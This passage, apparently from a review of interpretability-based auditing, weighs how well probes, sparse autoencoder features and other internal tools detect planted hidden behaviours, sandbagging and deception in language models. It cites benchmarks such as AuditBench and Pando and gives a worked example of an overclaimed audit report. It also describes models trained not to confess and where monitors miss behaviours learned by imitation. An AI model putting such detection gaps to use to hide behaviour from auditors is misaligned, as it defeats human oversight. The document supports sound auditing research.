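Error rates also determine what an alarm means. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agent runs contain sabotage, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct. The monitor is still very useful to a team that can review 1,089 runs instead of 100,000, but an alarm alone does not justify accusing the model of sabotage in that run.

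If a detector that reads only the text performs as well as the probe, the probe may still be worth using because it needs less compute, but its accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything beyond what is in the transcript.

### Do internal readings help auditors?

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure whether auditors do better with access to a model's internals. Most use models in which researchers have planted a behaviour, so that the correct answer is known.

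Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model to show each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

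With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the target's internals. It had a helper model write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of as an assistant. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training. Steering models towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued these false leads.

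Internal readings did sometimes help the agent find a behaviour. One model was trained to criticise AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With features from a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw signs of AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them, and found the behaviour in 8 runs. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with a tool that used only prompts. In other cases, the features pointed to the right topic but the agent still failed to work out the behaviour.

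These figures measure how well tools produce leads. An agent with ten guesses can be wrong nine times and still succeed, and every model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. The sandbagging game included models that weren't sandbagging, and the blue team wrongly flagged all three in its first attempt. When the team could also train the models, it fine-tuned each one on a single correct answer. This restored Cedar's hidden ability, and the team identified Cedar as a sandbagger. But some of the models that weren't sandbagging improved too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The game involved one blue team and very few models, so it can't provide general error rates.

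Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) note in *Pando* that an internal tool may seem to help when the auditor could have got the same information by asking the model. To control for this, they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules, such as approving a request only when logging is off and the risk is high. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An agent saw ten decisions by each model and predicted 90 more.

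| Extra information for the agent | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Each figure is uncertain by about two points. Asking the model worked best when it told the truth and slightly hurt when it did not. Relevance patching helped in all three conditions, while the lens and the features did not reliably help in any. This is probably because relevance patching is a gradient method, and gradient methods estimate how the answer would change if part of the input changed. Whether an item of information belonged to the model's rule explained 56 per cent of the variation in relevance patching's scores,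 but only 2 per cent in the lens's. The lens's scores depended mostly on which item it was reading, whether or not the model used that item. The models were small and their rules artificial, but both should have made the rules easier to find.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to read, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a function called with the values 10 and 2, answering 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake.

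An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 read such transcripts and predicted whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It could also consult sparse autoencoder features or one of two kinds of model trained to describe activations in words. Across 1,294 predictions about Gemma, none of these tools helped. Depending on the settings, they changed the agent's score by −0.012 to +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never mentioned that one caused the other. In the descriptions from one tool, a judge model found an explicit causal statement for 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

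Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agent intervene, because this would have given it the answer. They tested only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal, so internal tools may do better on other questions. But when auditors can edit the prompt, they should do so before consulting a lens or a list of features. A full investigation with 10 to 15 such experiments cost about two dollars.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones because narrow training leaves traces that have nothing to do with the prompt. If a model trained to hide a secret word shows that word in its activations while discussing something else, the word stands out. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so signs of it in the activations do not look out of place.

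Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that the way researchers plant a behaviour greatly affects how often a tool can identify it. They trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tried to make each quirk equally strong across training methods. A tool that answers questions about activations identified the quirk 41 per cent of the time on average. When they trained other models to imitate the first ones, the tool's success rate fell to 16 per cent, and to under 6 per cent for models that imitated teachers trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Success also depends on the type of behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), internal tools helped an agent find racial bias planted in clinical models, but steering made the agent worse at finding age bias.

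A tool's success on one benchmark is therefore a reason to try it in an audit, but auditors cannot assume it will have the same detection rate on a commercial model. They may also be able to find a good lead without an internal reading. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a tool had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave older language models only a description of the behaviour. The models named the cause within three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but auditors can run the same comparison on their own leads.

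### Agreement with a published explanation

Researchers often test an automated interpretability tool by checking whether it reproduces an earlier paper's findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues show why this agreement is weak evidence. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designed its own experiments and described what each component does in six published circuits. It seemed competitive with the human researchers, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments.

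Some of the published answers were doubtful. One paper had described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that disagreed with the paper would have lost marks for what may have been a better description.

The agent could also have known the answers in advance. When asked about the best-known circuit without any experimental data, Claude listed its heads and their roles from memory, though it did not mention this knowledge while working as an agent. The researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results to see how much the agent relied on them. Its accuracy fell substantially once noise made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, so memory alone does not explain its accuracy. With less noise, accuracy barely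 changed, either because the agent remembered the answers or because it could still see the pattern in the results.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. By this measure, the groups of heads in the published papers were more coherent than random groups in all five tasks, and the agent's groups were on average in between. The test can show that heads belong in the same group, but not that anyone has described their job correctly. An auditor who receives a description from an agent should therefore ask it to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has published, and then run that experiment.

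### Readings in developers' reports

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used interpretability tools in its cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it, was reasoning about how it would be graded, or had negative emotions that it did not express. They note that most examples in the cards come with warnings about how far to trust the tools. The researchers work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme, so this is not an outside review.

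The warnings are appropriate, but a reader can't learn from them how often a tool is wrong. A plausible reading is also hardest to refute when the question has no known answer. Similar tools have failed on questions with known answers, which is a reason to treat such readings as leads unless the developer also reports an intervention. The blackmail experiment that removed words such as "fake" from Sonnet 4.5's activations is much better evidence about whether the model recognizes tests than the words alone. A reader of a system card should look for such an experiment and its controls.

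### A standard for causal claims

Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability claims on five dimensions:

- whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions
- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- whether the result is stable across random seeds, settings and paraphrases
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific
- whether the explanation helps people

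Two of their measures are especially useful in an audit. The first is specificity:

specificity = size of the effect on the target behaviour / sum of the sizes of the effects on all behaviours tested

Suppose removing a feature reduces deceptive answers by 30 percentage points and changes three other behaviours by 5, 5 and 10 points. Specificity is 30/50, or 0.6. If the auditor had tested only one other behaviour, and it had changed by 5 points, specificity would have been 30/35, or about 0.86. The score therefore means little without a list of the behaviours tested, and the auditor should choose those behaviours before seeing the results.

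The other measure is the usefulness of an explanation:

usefulness = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

*Pando* makes essentially this comparison with a language model in place of a person. When the models gave no explanations, relevance patching scored 4.7 points (79.7 − 75.0) and the logit lens scored −0.4. An auditor could do the same by asking colleagues to predict the model's answers to new prompts and showing only half of the colleagues the explanation.

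Barez and colleagues recommend training a probe with different random seeds and examples, testing it on several kinds of data, and intervening on its direction. They acknowledge that pass marks may lack a theoretical basis and that testing all five dimensions of their framework can take too many resources to be practical. It seems reasonable to require all five only for claims about causes. The framework is less helpful for alarms because it doesn't include a false-alarm rate, which the auditor has to add.

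### Concluding that a behaviour is absent

The value of a blank reading depends on the method's detection rate. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If the method detects 41 per cent of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm, a blank result lowers the chance to

(0.20 × 0.59) / (0.20 × 0.59 + 0.80) = 0.13

With a detection rate of 16 per cent, a negative result only lowers the probability that the model has the behaviour to 0.17. Szablewski and colleagues found these average rates for quirks planted directly and quirks learned by imitation. An auditor would not know which of these kinds of model a real one resembles, so an auditor who measures the detection rate by planting the behaviour in copies of the model should plant it in several ways, including by imitation, and report both the lowest and the average rate.

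Even a causal test can't rule out deception, because the model may deceive by a route the test did not cover. An auditor can report that a method with a stated detection rate found nothing, and combine this with tests of the model's behaviour. No internal reading described so far would support certifying a model as free of deception.

### One finding, written twice

Suppose an audit team tests a customer-service model with a deception probe and writes:

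> The model does not deceive customers. Our probe detects deception with 91 per cent accuracy. It flagged only 43 of 2,000 customer conversations, and all 43 were false alarms.

The numbers may all be correct, but the first sentence does not follow from them. A version that the evidence could support would be:

> We tested version 3.1 of the model with a linear probe on layer 30, read at the last token of each answer. We had trained 120 probes and chose this one using separate data. On new conversations, half of them containing lies we instructed the model to tell, the probe caught 84 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the honest answers. A classifier that saw only the text caught 79 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. The probe caught 55 per cent of the lies the model told without an instruction. It flagged 43 of 2,000 customer conversations, about as many as false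 alarms alone would produce, and our reviewers found no lies in them. Replacing what the probe reads with values from deceptive runs changed the model's answers no more than equally large random changes did. The probe is usable as an alarm for instructed lies. We have not shown that the model uses what the probe reads, or that the model never deceives customers.

The 91 per cent in the first version is the average of 84 and 98 per cent, and it leaves out the much lower detection rate of 55 per cent for lies the model told without being instructed to. If that lower rate applies to customer conversations, as many as 1 in 370 could contain a lie and the probe would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching none in 2,000 conversations.

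A report on an internal reading should record at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, and the layer and token position of the reading
- how many layers, heads, features or probes the team inspected, and how it chose the ones it reports
- where the training and test examples came from, who labelled them, and the error rate for each kind of example
- the controls, including a text-only baseline, a null model, and random changes of matched size
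- every intervention, with its replacement values or strength, and the results of those that failed

Failed tests are the easiest item to leave out, but they are often the most important to a reader. If the corrected finding omitted the failed replacement test, a developer might try to make the model more honest by removing the probe's direction, then conclude that this had worked because the probe no longer detects anything.
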